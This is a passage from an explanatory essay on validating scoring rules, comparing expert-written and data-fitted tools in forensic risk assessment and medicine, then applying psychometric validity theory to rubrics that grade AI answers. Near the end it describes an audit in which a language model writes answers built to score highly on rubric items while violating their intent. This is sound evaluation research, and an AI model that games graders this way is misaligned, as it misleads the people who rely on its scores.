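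A hospital could combine the two approaches by using a formula to decide who needs attention and asking clinicians to work out what kind.

### Why the tie is less surprising than it looks

The flat maximum explains part of the tie between the VRAG and the HCR-20, because the two tools have similar items. Both draw on past offending, alcohol or drug problems, and psychopathy. In Guy's review, the Psychopathy Checklist alone predicted antisocial behavior with an average AUC of .67, about the same as the complete tools. The VRAG and the HCR-20 may be equally accurate largely because they share their best predictor, psychopathy.

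The VRAG subtracts points for schizophrenia, whereas the HCR-20 counts active symptoms of major mental illness as a risk factor. A diagnosis and active symptoms are different things, so both tools could be right. If one of them scores its item in the wrong direction, the mistake would matter little in a long list. With 20 equally important items that correlate .2 with one another, a total that scores one item backward still correlates .98 with the correct total.

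Incomplete outcome records could also hide a difference between the tools, though random gaps would hide little of it. In Ogonah and colleagues' review, 47 of the 50 studies measured violence by recorded offenses, and only three used reports from the patients or people who knew them. Much violence never reaches the police. Suppose that 30% of released patients become violent and that the records include a random half of them. A tool with a true AUC of .75 would then appear to have an AUC of .71, and a tool with a true AUC of .70 would appear to have an AUC of .66.

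Gaps in offense records are harder to dismiss when they aren't random. If the police watch people with criminal records more closely, those people are more likely to face charges for the same behavior. Both tools count past offenses, so both would be rated as more accurate for predicting who gets caught. So a tie on recorded offenses doesn't show that the tools are equally good at predicting violence itself.

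The qualification that applied to Dawes's data sets applies here too, and it is the most important one for anyone who writes rubrics. Earlier studies had already linked the HCR-20's items to violence, so only the weights were left to judgment. The tie is good evidence that experts can do without fitted weights when they have that kind of research to draw on. It is much weaker evidence about a list that experts write from general knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

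The HCR-20 is also one of the few risk tools that have been tested thoroughly. Ogonah and colleagues write that more than 400 tools for assessing the risk of violence and offending exist, and their review found studies of 36. Only the HCR-20, the VRAG and the Static-99 had enough large independent tests to pool for violent reoffending. Expert-built tools that nobody has tested properly may be much worse, and some tested ones have been disappointing. Guy reports that the ERASOR, a structured judgment tool for sexual reoffending among adolescents, predicted that outcome with an AUC of only .61.

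A list that predicts one outcome can fail to predict a related one. Experts chose the HCR-20's items with care, and the items predict violence in general reasonably well. But in two samples with 350 people, their sum predicted sexual violence with an AUC of .46, which is no better than guessing. Researchers found this only because they had records of who had committed sexual offenses.

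## In medicine, how have rules written by consensus fared against rules derived from data?

Hospitals offer a cleaner test than prisons because they know which of their patients died. They also use both scores written by panels of doctors and scores that researchers fitted to patient records. In studies that ran both kinds on the same patients, the best fitted scores usually had a higher AUC, but only by .01 to .04. The gap between a good panel-written score and a poor one is much larger.

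### Two ways to write a medical rule

Panels often use the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously and see the group's results between rounds. The anonymity keeps a forceful member from swaying the others. Vergouw, Heymans and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice*, used it to choose items for predicting which patients would still have shoulder pain three months after seeing their doctor. They recruited 41 British and Dutch professionals, mostly general practitioners and physiotherapists, who worked in three rounds:

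1. The panel scored 46 possible items from a review of earlier research, from 1 (not at all predictive) to 5 (highly predictive). They also suggested 19 more.
2. After seeing the results, each member ranked the ten most important items, giving 10 points to the strongest and 1 to the weakest.
3. The panel voted on the ten items with the most points, and members could replace up to three. Only 42% accepted the list at first, mainly because some items overlapped. After the researchers swapped in the most popular replacements, 97% accepted it.

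This gave the researchers a list of items but no weights. To produce a working score, a panel also has to assign points, as a group of European intensive care specialists did at a meeting in Versailles in 1994. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, they chose six organ systems, including the lungs, liver and kidneys, and graded the failure of each from 0 to 4. Hospitals still use the resulting Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

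Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, started from patient records when they built a shorter score, the qSOFA or "quick SOFA". A data-derived rule should go through three stages, and they completed the first two:

1. **Derivation.** They took the records of 74,453 hospital encounters in which doctors suspected an infection, and noted who died in the hospital. For each measurement, they found the cut-off that best separated the deaths from the survivors. A regression then added items one at a time, with a penalty for each extra item. It kept three: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness.
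2. **Validation.** They tested the score on 74,454 other encounters from the same 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They then tested it on 706,399 encounters from 165 other hospitals and emergency services, which is called external validation.
3. **Impact.** Someone compares patients whose doctors use the rule with patients whose doctors don't, ideally in a randomized trial. An accurate rule helps nobody if doctors ignore it or already know which patients are in danger.

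Rules often combine the two methods. Seymour and colleagues used data to choose the items in the qSOFA but gave each item one point, "favoring simplicity over accuracy". The regression would have given reduced alertness about one and a half times the weight of low blood pressure. In the shoulder pain study, a panel chose the items and a regression set the weights.

### Do experts choose the right items?

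Vergouw and colleagues tested the panel's ten items on 587 Dutch patients. They counted pain as persistent if it had improved by less than half after three months. One version of the panel's model turned every item into a yes-or-no answer, and another kept the original scales where possible. A third model used six items that a statistical procedure had selected from the same patients' data.

All three models got their weights from a regression on those 587 patients. The study therefore compares two ways of choosing items and does not test whether experts can set weights.

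| Model | AUC as fitted | AUC corrected for overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's items, all yes or no | .656 | .627 |
| Panel's items, on scales where possible | .679 | .651 |
| Statistically selected items | .702 | .688 |

After the correction, the statistical model scored .037 higher than the better panel model, which probably overstates its advantage. The correction lowered the statistical model's score by only .014 and the panel model's by .028, although only the statistical model's items had been chosen by searching these patients' data. A correction that fully accounted for that search should have lowered the statistical model's score more. Vergouw and colleagues also had to use an existing data set, which didn't measure every item the way the panel had proposed.

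The fitted weights are more informative than the totals because they show which of the panel's opinions held up. The panel ranked duration of symptoms first, and patients who had been in pain for more than 11 weeks did have about two and a half times the odds of persistent pain compared with those in pain for less than 6 weeks. But neck pain, which every panel member wanted on the list, had a weight close to zero, as did the belief that activity makes the shoulder worse, which the panel ranked fourth. Neck pain may have added little because another item already covered pain elsewhere in the body.

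Each extra point of initial pain, on a scale from 0 to 10, lowered the odds of persistent pain by 14%. Doctors who set the scoring themselves might well have counted severe pain as raising the risk.

### Two consensus scores for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and no single test can confirm it. A consensus conference in 1991 defined it as an infection plus at least two of the four signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which are an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count.

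Seymour and colleagues compared the SIRS, the SOFA and the qSOFA on the same patients, along with the LODS (Logistic Organ Dysfunction System), an older score with statistically fitted points. The table gives the AUC for death in the hospital in the half of the records set aside for testing. Each AUC is for the score combined with the patient's age, sex, race and other illnesses. Those factors alone gave .58 in intensive care and .69 elsewhere.

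| Score | How it was built | Intensive care (7,932 encounters) | Elsewhere (66,522 encounters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | Consensus, four yes-or-no signs | .64 | .76 |
| SOFA | Consensus, six organ systems graded 0 to 4 | .74 | .79 |
| qSOFA | Items from regression, one point each | .66 | .81 |
| LODS | Weights from regression | .75 | .82 |

In intensive care, the SOFA performed about as well as the LODS, although nobody had fitted the SOFA's points to data. The difference of .01 was not statistically significant. The flat maximum would lead us to expect a small difference, since the two scores assess many of the same organs and differ mostly in their points. According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, the task force that revised the definition of sepsis chose the SOFA because it was simpler.

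The SIRS and the SOFA both came from panels, but the SOFA did better by .10, probably because of what it measures. The SIRS counts signs such as fever and a fast pulse, which are normal reactions to infection, and most people who have them recover. The SOFA scores organ failure, and patients whose kidneys and lungs are failing are much more likely to die. The SOFA also has a range of 24 points instead of 4, so it can separate the very ill from the moderately ill.

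Outside intensive care, the qSOFA did slightly better than the SOFA. A nurse can score the qSOFA with only a blood pressure cuff, but much of the information the SOFA needs was missing. In the records used to derive the qSOFA, staff had not measured bilirubin, which indicates liver function, in 62% of encounters outside intensive care, or the blood oxygen ratio in 74%. The researchers counted missing values as normal.

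The qSOFA did worse in other hospitals. The review *Sepsis* describes a study of about 180,000 intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand, in which the SOFA had an AUC of .753, the qSOFA .607 and the SIRS .589. The qSOFA, though derived from nearly 75,000 records, did only slightly better than the 1991 checklist (SIRS) and far worse than the Versailles score (SOFA). Seymour and colleagues suggest that ventilators and blood pressure drugs interfere with the signs that the qSOFA relies on.

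Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS*, pooled 26 studies of patients outside intensive care, where the qSOFA should work best. The qSOFA had an AUC of .69, compared with .63 for the SIRS. But at its usual cut-off of two points, it caught only 46% of the patients who died, compared with 70% in Seymour and colleagues' test.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with suspected sepsis will die. At the pooled rates, the qSOFA flags 46 of them, along with 162 of the 900 who will survive. The SIRS flags 82 of those who will die and 684 of the survivors. Neither result is much use to a busy emergency department, and the better choice depends on whether catching 36 more of the patients who will die justifies 522 more false alarms. Wang and colleagues think that screening for sepsis should favor catching more cases. A regression on deaths can't determine how to weigh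 the two kinds of error, so someone has to set the cut-off by judgment even when the items come from data.

### Early warning scores

Nurses on ordinary wards use early warning scores to decide when to call a doctor. The Royal College of Physicians launched one of these, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in 2012. It gives points for each vital sign according to the range the reading falls in. According to *Validation of MEWS, NEWS, NEWS-2 and qSOFA for different infection foci*, a breathing rate of 12 to 20 per minute earns no points, 21 to 24 earns 2, and 25 or more earns 3. A working group chose the points by judgment, adapting an earlier score.

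*Logistic early warning scores to predict death* compared the NEWS with a regression-fitted score on patients recovering from heart surgery. The fitted score predicted death, cardiac arrest and unplanned returns to intensive care with an AUC of .778, against .754 for the NEWS. When both raised false alarms on 8% of the observations without an event, the fitted score caught 43% of the events and the NEWS 40%. The fitted score was derived from the same patient population, so the gain might be smaller at other hospitals.

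*Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* ranked many scores on one group of hospital patients. The eCART, which researchers had derived statistically, had an AUC of .674, compared with .652 for the NEWS, .641 for the SIRS and .593 for the qSOFA. A patient's average heart rate alone had an AUC of .627. The qSOFA, a three-item rule also derived from data, therefore predicted deterioration worse than heart rate, which is just one of the four SIRS signs. This suggests that a data-derived rule can predict poorly when staff use it for patients or outcomes that differ from those in its original data.

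### When the outcome criterion is an expert's diagnosis

Rheumatologists have built some of medicine's most carefully weighted consensus rules. The American College of Rheumatology and its European counterpart published joint criteria for rheumatoid arthritis in 2010 and for lupus in 2019. Researchers use them to decide which patients to include in studies.

The experts set the weights by comparing pairs of patients and choosing which one was more likely to have rheumatoid arthritis. Suppose one patient has five swollen small joints and no antibodies typical of the disease, and another has two swollen small joints and a low level of those antibodies. An expert who chooses the second patient implies that the antibodies deserve more points than the extra joints. Each choice rules out some sets of points, and after enough choices only a narrow range remains. In the final criteria, the first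 patient gets 3 points for these features and the second gets 4. A patient needs 6 of the 10 available points to be classified as having the disease.

The lupus criteria also avoid two of the problems with plain addition. Nobody can qualify without a positive test for a certain group of antibodies, however many points the other items would give. Within each group of related signs, only the one with the most points counts, so overlapping signs aren't counted more than once.

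Neither disease has a definitive test, so the researchers compared the criteria with the diagnoses of specialists, who had seen the same antibody results and examined the same joints that the criteria count. An item will therefore look accurate if it gives points for a sign that specialists rely on too much, and useless if it gives points for an important sign they overlook. High agreement shows that the criteria reproduce the specialists' judgments, but it isn't independent evidence that those judgments are right. The arthritis group did begin with data on which patients' doctors prescribed methotrexate, a standard treatment, within a year, but those prescriptions were also doctors' decisions.

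The circularity does little harm if the criteria are meant to help studies in different countries enroll similar patients, but it matters more if someone takes the agreement as evidence that the criteria predict who will become disabled.

Fitting the weights to data doesn't remove the problem. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software that gives each chest X-ray a probability for each of 22 abnormalities. Radiologists and the manufacturer picked five that seemed relevant to cancer, such as "mass" and "nodule". The first version of the alarm flagged an X-ray if any of the five probabilities exceeded its own preset cut-off. The second combined the same five using weights from a regression, and the third used four abnormalities selected by statistical procedures.

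On 983 X-rays not used for fitting, the AUCs were .68 for the preset alarm, .84 for the fitted weights and .87 for the statistically selected items. Much of the gap between the first two comes from comparing a yes-or-no alarm with graded scores, which have an advantage on this measure. Another set of 979 X-rays allows a fairer comparison, because all three versions raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of the images without suspected cancer. The preset alarm caught 43% of the suspicious X-rays, the fitted weights caught 56%, and the statistically selected items caught 60%. Fitting therefore helped, mostly by changing how the software combined the items rather than which items it used.

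But the outcome the study used was the verdict of other radiologists who looked at the same X-rays, not a later diagnosis of cancer. The fitted versions are therefore close to models of radiologists' judgment. Their success shows that the radiologists' list was a poor description of how radiologists read X-rays with this software. One of the statistically selected items was the software's probability of tuberculosis, which Duncan and colleagues do not think reflected actual tuberculosis in these patients.

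Seymour and colleagues avoided this circularity by using death as the outcome, since death is not a matter of opinion. But many people die in hospitals without having sepsis. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* found that the SOFA predicted death better in patients without an infection than in patients with one. The SOFA is evidently a good measure of how ill someone is, but its AUC for death is weak evidence that it identifies sepsis.

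### How often does anyone check?

A data-derived rule has been fitted to at least one set of outcomes, but many rules get little further testing. *Clinical prediction rules* (1997) reviewed 30 rules from four leading medical journals. It found that 11 of 14 rules had been tested prospectively, on new patients. Researchers had measured the effect on what doctors do for only one of the 30.

Twenty years later, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomized trials of diagnostic rules. Only three had a patient outcome, such as symptoms, as their main result, while most measured doctors' decisions. In five trials on sore throats, rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. For suspected appendicitis, rules didn't reduce the number of burst appendixes, and the apparent drop in unnecessary operations could have been due to chance.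 Most of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias.

The evidence that these rules beat doctors is also weaker than the older literature on formulas suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between rules and doctors who judged the same patients. It included only rules that researchers had derived statistically and then tested on new patients, so it provides no evidence about panel-written rules.

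In 36 of the 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in 9 of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons and fewer in 2. The rule never both missed fewer diagnoses and ruled out the disease in more patients.

Most of the differences were trade-offs. In a study of 8,138 patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, a rule called PERC caught 96% of the clots, while the doctors' own estimates caught 71%, counting an estimate of 15% or more as a suspicion. But the rule cleared only 24% of the patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. The rule's designers and the doctors had set different thresholds. In a similar study of 7,940 patients, the widely used Wells score caught 68% of the clots and the doctors 69%, with almost the same number of false alarms.

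The doctors did much better here than the counselors and psychologists in the older studies because they had examined the patients themselves. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they had also filled in a structured form, which may have made them consider the rule's items before giving an opinion. Most of the medical studies had serious flaws, some of which favored the rules, because researchers often applied a rule afterward and may have known the diagnosis.

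Other flaws favored the doctors. In two of three studies of injured ankles, doctors' judgment would have sent fewer people for X-rays than the Ottawa Ankle Rules did. The doctors probably knew that the patients could or would have an X-ray anyway, so they risked nothing by saying that an ankle looked fine. In a randomized trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, 99.6% of patients got an X-ray when emergency doctors decided, compared with 79% when staff applied the rules. Comparing only the accuracy of the doctors and the rules would not have shown this benefit.

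### What outcome records changed

Corrections to consensus scores based on later data have mainly changed what the scores measure. One Danish early warning score gave no points for needing extra oxygen. *Including oxygen supplement in the early warning score* added 2 points for it, and the AUC for death within seven days rose from .79 to .81. The NEWS, which already had an item for oxygen, reached .83.

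The NEWS gives the same 2 points to everyone on oxygen, however much they need. *The effect of fractional inspired oxygen concentration on early warning score performance* tested a version with graded points on patients who needed oxygen, and the AUC rose from .811 to .823. The new version identified 173 more admissions that ended in death or an emergency transfer, out of 83,304. *Oxygen therapy in early warning scores*, which reviewed 16 models, also found that graded points improved the scores. These gains are small, but identifying 173 more such admissions is a good reason to change the chart.

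After seeing Seymour and colleagues' results, the sepsis task force replaced the SIRS criteria with the SOFA score. Reweighting the four yes-or-no SIRS signs would not have identified the patients who will die, because the signs are also common in people who recover.

The SOFA itself has been revised much more gently. A task force published a new version, SOFA-2, in 2025. *Rationale and methodological approach* describes how experts first defined the failure of each organ and proposed grades from 0 to 4, using meetings, Delphi rounds and reviews of research. They then tested their choices on patient records. *Development and validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* reports that they used data from about 2.1 million patients for development and 1.2 million more for external validation.

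SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems from Versailles, with new variables and cut-offs. According to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, the AUC for death rose from .77 with the original score to .79 with SOFA-2. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* reports that the two versions are similarly accurate and that the improvement is in grades that fit modern treatments better. This is an impressive record for a score that a committee wrote in the 1990s.

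The SOFA probably held up because the experts who wrote it knew a lot about how organs fail, and because organ failure can directly cause death. Shoulder specialists had less knowledge to draw on, and some of their favorite items turned out to predict nothing. Even the SOFA's experts needed patient records to correct one of their guesses. According to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, the task force had planned to add the gut and the immune system to the six organ systems. It dropped the immune system for lack of content validity, which a panel can assess by asking its own members, and dropped the gut because patients' outcomes showed that it didn't predict well enough.

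## How can a rubric be validated when there is no outcome to check it against?

The task force that revised the SOFA score could check its experts' ideas against patient records. People who write rubrics for AI answers can also consult experts, but they usually have no outcome records to check the experts' ideas against. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because no record shows how anxious or intelligent a person really is. They have developed several ways to validate a test without such records, and each can catch some of the faults a rubric might have.

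*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how well test scores agree with a result that appears later, and concurrent validity is how well they agree with something measured at about the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Content validity is whether the items fairly sample what the tester cares about. Construct validity is whether the test measures the quality, such as anxiety, that its makers say it measures.

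Bansal and colleagues tested concurrent validity by comparing their rubric's scores with expert grades, but the grades may be no better than the rubric. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who measures "compulsive rigidity" by whether patients count the dots in a figure, and checks the results against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the man straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so a disagreement between the test and the psychiatrist doesn't show which is wrong. The rheumatologists who checked their criteria against specialists' diagnoses had a similar problem.

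### Do experts think the items belong?

To establish content validity, a test maker defines everything the test should cover and then samples from it systematically. For the earlier stroke question, a rubric writer would list everything a good answer has to do, such as getting the user to call for help, and check that the rubric's items cover the list.

In practice, people usually ask a panel about each item. The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed the best-known way to count the panel's answers in 1975, when American courts were starting to ask whether employment tests had anything to do with the job. Each expert marks an item as essential, as useful but not essential, or as not necessary. If N experts vote and n of them choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

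ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If 4 of 5 experts call an item "essential", the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. It would be 1 if all five did, 0.2 if three did, and −0.2 if two did. The ratio is just the share of experts who call the item essential, rescaled so that an even split gives zero.

Lawshe also published a table of the lowest ratio that chance would rarely produce for each panel size. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, found that nobody had recorded how his colleague Lowell Schipper calculated the table. The table also requires a higher ratio from nine experts than from eight, although the requirement should fall as the panel grows. For a panel of five, the original table requires .99 and the recalculated one requires .736, so four of five experts saying "essential" isn't enough under either. If five people chose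 between "essential" and "not essential" by flipping coins, at least four would say "essential" 19% of the time.

The same ratio of 0.6 does pass with ten experts, and eight of them have to agree to reach it. With 40 experts, 26 are enough to pass. But a pass only shows that the experts weren't voting at random, which is a low bar for people who know the subject.

The method takes little effort and can show a rubric writer that colleagues consider an item pointless, but not whether they are right. Neck pain, a unanimous choice of the shoulder pain panel, would have had something like a perfect ratio, although it added almost nothing to the predictions. Voting on a list also can't reveal an item missing from it, unless the experts can suggest more, as the shoulder panel could.

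### Why agreement between raters is not validity

Reports on AI rubrics often include how well two verifiers agree, or how well a verifier agrees with a person. Such agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the score doesn't depend much on who gives it. If a rubric's only item were "the answer is longer than 200 words", any two verifiers would agree almost perfectly, but the score wouldn't measure whether the advice was safe.

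Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. In classical test theory, scores can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of their reliability. Scores with a reliability of .81 could correlate up to .90 with real quality, but they could also be uncorrelated with it.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, describe a case where raters agreed best on the wrong things. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 essays on a 100-point rubric with 16 items. Students wrote six of the essays and four language models wrote the rest. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' 53.4.

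The readers' average total scores were quite reliable (.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but reliability was only .23 for natural Korean phrasing and .41 for creative content. Students had the highest average on both of these items. By the square-root rule, the phrasing scores could correlate at most about .48 with natural phrasing, and the creativity scores at most about .64 with real creativity.

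Correct spelling and a suitable register, two items on which a language model can hardly fail, accounted for 45% of the models' lead. The readers gave the models' spelling the maximum rating all 72 times. Someone who looked only at the reliability of the total score would conclude that the readers had measured writing quality well, but they were much less successful at measuring the parts that are hard to count.

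Language models used as verifiers show a similar pattern. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two of them graded three AI research tools on 65 questions with 931 rubric items. They ranked the tools in the same order and gave the same mark on 78.5% of the item decisions, which is a kappa of .53 after correcting for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed on 28% of the items about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. Deleting every item on which verifiers disagreed would make the rubric more reliable, but it would then miss much of what makes research good.

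Items can also agree too well. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency, meaning that people who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, may lower a test's validity. A rubric made up of ten items about clear writing would be very consistent, but it would measure only clear writing.

### Construct validity: checking what a score should and shouldn't go with

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases where neither an outcome criterion nor an agreed list of content fully defines the quality being measured. The test maker states a theory about the quality, uses it to predict what the scores should be related to, and checks those predictions.

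"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" uses the example of an invented test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim that X predicts sweating. A claim that X measures anxiety also requires ruling out other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. More studies would help rule these out. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an established anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety disorders score highest on it. X is almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

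Cronbach and Meehl call the set of predicted relations a nomological network. None of these relations is the outcome criterion, but the claim that a test measures anxiety becomes more believable as more of them hold up. The network can even replace the evidence that first supported a measure. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. But thermometers gave more regular results than touch did and fit a theory of heat, so today we trust a thermometer over a hand.

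The stroke rubric could be tested in a similar way. If its score measures how safe and useful advice is, then a neurologist's answers should generally score higher than a first-year student's, and removing the warning from a good answer should lower its score a lot. People who read a high-scoring answer should be better at saying what they would do next than people who read a low-scoring one. The score shouldn't depend much on length or a confident tone.

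The correlations can also put rough limits on how valid the score is. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, although its makers define creativity as independent of knowledge. At least 16% (.40²) of the reliable variation in the scores then has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, if rubric scores correlated .60 with answer length, and length had nothing to do with the quality the rubric was meant to measure, at least 36% of the variation would be irrelevant.

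This approach can give developers several independent chances to find out that a rubric measures the wrong thing. However, it needs a theory specific enough to be proved wrong. Cronbach and Meehl complain that test makers instead offered "a finespun network of rationalizations", and add that someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the validation. The procedure also takes a lot of work. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

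AI rubrics are harder to validate because a test like HealthBench has a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and nobody will build a network of predictions around every list. Testing whether scores from the whole collection match predictions is more realistic, but it could hide a bad list among good ones.

### Two ways to measure the wrong thing

By the late twentieth century, many test makers treated evidence of one type of validity as a substitute for evidence of another. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick called this view fragmented and incomplete, and argued for a single concept of validity that covers what a score means, the values it implies and the social consequences of using it.

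Messick describes two main threats to validity that are useful for a rubric writer to know. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what matters, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to what matters.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of rubrics that omit a requirement and rubrics that add an irrelevant one. A user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric scores only tone, grammar and spelling, so an email with no subject line can get full marks. Another user asks for a haiku about winter, and the rubric gives five points for at least five academic citations. Few experts would write the second rubric, but subtler irrelevant items are easy to write. A third rubric gives points for listing at least ten advantages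 and ten disadvantages, which a model can satisfy by padding.

Readers can often check a rubric for the two threats without any data, but whether something is irrelevant depends on what the score is for. Spelling is fair to score if a teacher wants to know whether students can spell, but a large lead for spelling is little evidence that a language model writes better essays than a teenager. Park and Han's rubric gave half of its points to expression, while the official Korean framework it was adapted from gives expression 10 of 45. The models' essays also came out ahead under the other weightings the researchers tried, so the lead depends on more than that one choice.

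### Kane's chain of claims

Researchers after Messick have put more stress on how tests are used. Shepard (2016) argues that validity research should be organized around the particular uses of a test. She also calls Messick's matrix of the aspects of validity a mistake, because it separated things that belong together.

Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, made this idea practical by proposing that the person who uses a score write out the argument that leads from the test taker's performance to the decision, then check each step, starting with the weakest. The steps might look like this if a company used the stroke rubric, among many others, to decide which of two chatbots to release.

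| Step | Claim | A way to check it | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The verifier marks each item correctly | Compare its marks with physicians' marks | No |
| Generalization | The scores would be similar with other questions and another verifier | Repeat with new questions and verifiers | No |
| Extrapolation | Users who get higher-scoring answers are more likely to get the care they need | Follow users | Yes |
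| Decision | Releasing the higher-scoring chatbot does more good than releasing the other | Compare users of the two chatbots | Yes |

Most published evidence on rubrics concerns the top two rows. Flathers and colleagues were addressing the third when they wrote that HealthBench scores measure adherence to the rubric and not safety. Kane's approach produces no evidence of its own, so it can't make a rubric more valid, but it makes it harder to present good results on scoring as support for the decision.

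### Do the points match what matters?

Aich and colleagues applied several of these ideas to 60 human-written rubrics for evaluating AI, 30 from GDPval (a set of tasks from professional work) and 30 from Terminal-Bench (a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands). They calculated Lawshe's ratio for every item, then checked whether the items worth more points were the ones the panel considered more essential.

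They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the points put the items in the same order as the panel does and −1 if the order is reversed. One of their examples is a rubric with badly chosen points for a memo on whether to freeze a product called Palisade for outside review. The memo should recommend holding the freeze, because a safeguard failed. The rubric gives 5 points each for the correct filename, a certain error figure and clear headings, but only 1 for recommending the hold. If a panel gave the recommendation a ratio of 1, the error figure 0.6, the filename −0.2 and the headings −0.6, the rank correlation between points and ratios would be −.77.

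The average rank correlation across the real rubrics was .195. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that could be scored, so their points tended to rank less essential items above more essential ones. Another 12 rubrics could not be scored because the panel had given every item within each one the same ratio.

The panel behind these numbers contained no humans, which weakens the evidence that human rubric writers often misjudge what matters. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented five experts, each described in a line, such as an emergency medical director who focuses on whether the field data justify the paramedics' decisions. GPT-5.5 then voted as each of them. The five votes aren't independent, because the personas will share GPT-5.5's errors about emergency medicine, so Lawshe's reasoning about how many of five experts must agree doesn't apply.

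People's points and one language model's estimates of necessity therefore agree only weakly. The people or the model may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the data. The researchers repeated some of their work with three other models, but only to test how the average ratio responds to damaged items, not to repeat the comparison with the points.

The negative correlations in the 10 backward rubrics may also be weak evidence about those particular rubrics. The rubrics had about 14 items on average, and a rank correlation from so few items is very noisy. If the true correlation were .2 in every rubric, chance alone would make the observed correlation negative in about 11 of 48. The votes are also coarse, since five voters can produce only six different ratios. 83.5% of the points were on items that most of the personas called essential, so a rubric can count as backward because of how it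 orders items that all matter.

The study's other measure is the share of the score an answer can keep if it fails one essential item and satisfies everything else. Better ordering doesn't necessarily reduce that share. In the Palisade rubric, a memo that recommends the wrong thing loses 1 of 16 points and keeps 94% of the score. The researchers' improved version gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the error figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo keeps only 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

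Aich and colleagues report the worst case for each rubric, meaning the score a response can still get after missing only the essential item with the fewest points. The average for the human-written rubrics was 95%. Length alone can produce a figure this high, since a rubric with 20 essential items worth equal points also reaches 95%. Any long rubric that only adds up points will have a high figure, which is another reason to enforce essential requirements with a separate rule.

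The researchers also damaged the rubrics to test whether their measures could detect it. They had a language model introduce eight kinds of fault, such as replacing a check on substance with a word count. The average content validity ratio fell sharply when items rewarded something superficial. A simple classifier that used 17 measures identified the type of damage 75% of the time, compared with 57% for a strong language model that read the rubric and named the fault. But the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its original, and someone who has just written a rubric doesn't have a better version to compare it with.

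Such measures can favor worse rubrics. When the researchers merged pairs of items, the items' average relevance rose because each merged item touched on more of the task. Merging also makes a rubric harder to score consistently, so anyone who picks rubrics by average relevance will tend to get long, complicated items.

### Trying to cheat the rubric

Critics can also test a rubric by trying to get a high score without deserving it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, do this as part of an audit of general rubrics, which apply the same items to many different questions. Their audit covers four things:

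- **Structure.** Three language models vote on whether each item covers a single behavior, is clear about when it applies, and so on.
- **Reliability.** Different verifiers score the same answers, one verifier scores them repeatedly, and the researchers reword the items to see whether the scores change.
- **Fit to preferences.** The researchers check whether a language model that reads the rubric can predict which of two answers people preferred.
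- **Resistance to cheating.** One language model writes answers meant to score highly on an item while violating its intent. The verifier scores them out of 10. Another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer (7 or more) really deserved its score.

Under a vague rubric that rewards "helpful and factual" answers, a fluent reply might score highly even if it states a 60-day return window when the shop's policy is 30 days. The audit is designed to catch failures like this.

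Roy and colleagues ran the audit on rubrics produced by six automatic methods, including their own. The table gives averages over four sets of human preferences. Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Method that wrote the rubric | Agreement between verifiers | Attacks that succeeded | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | .58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | .56 | 52% | 67.5% |
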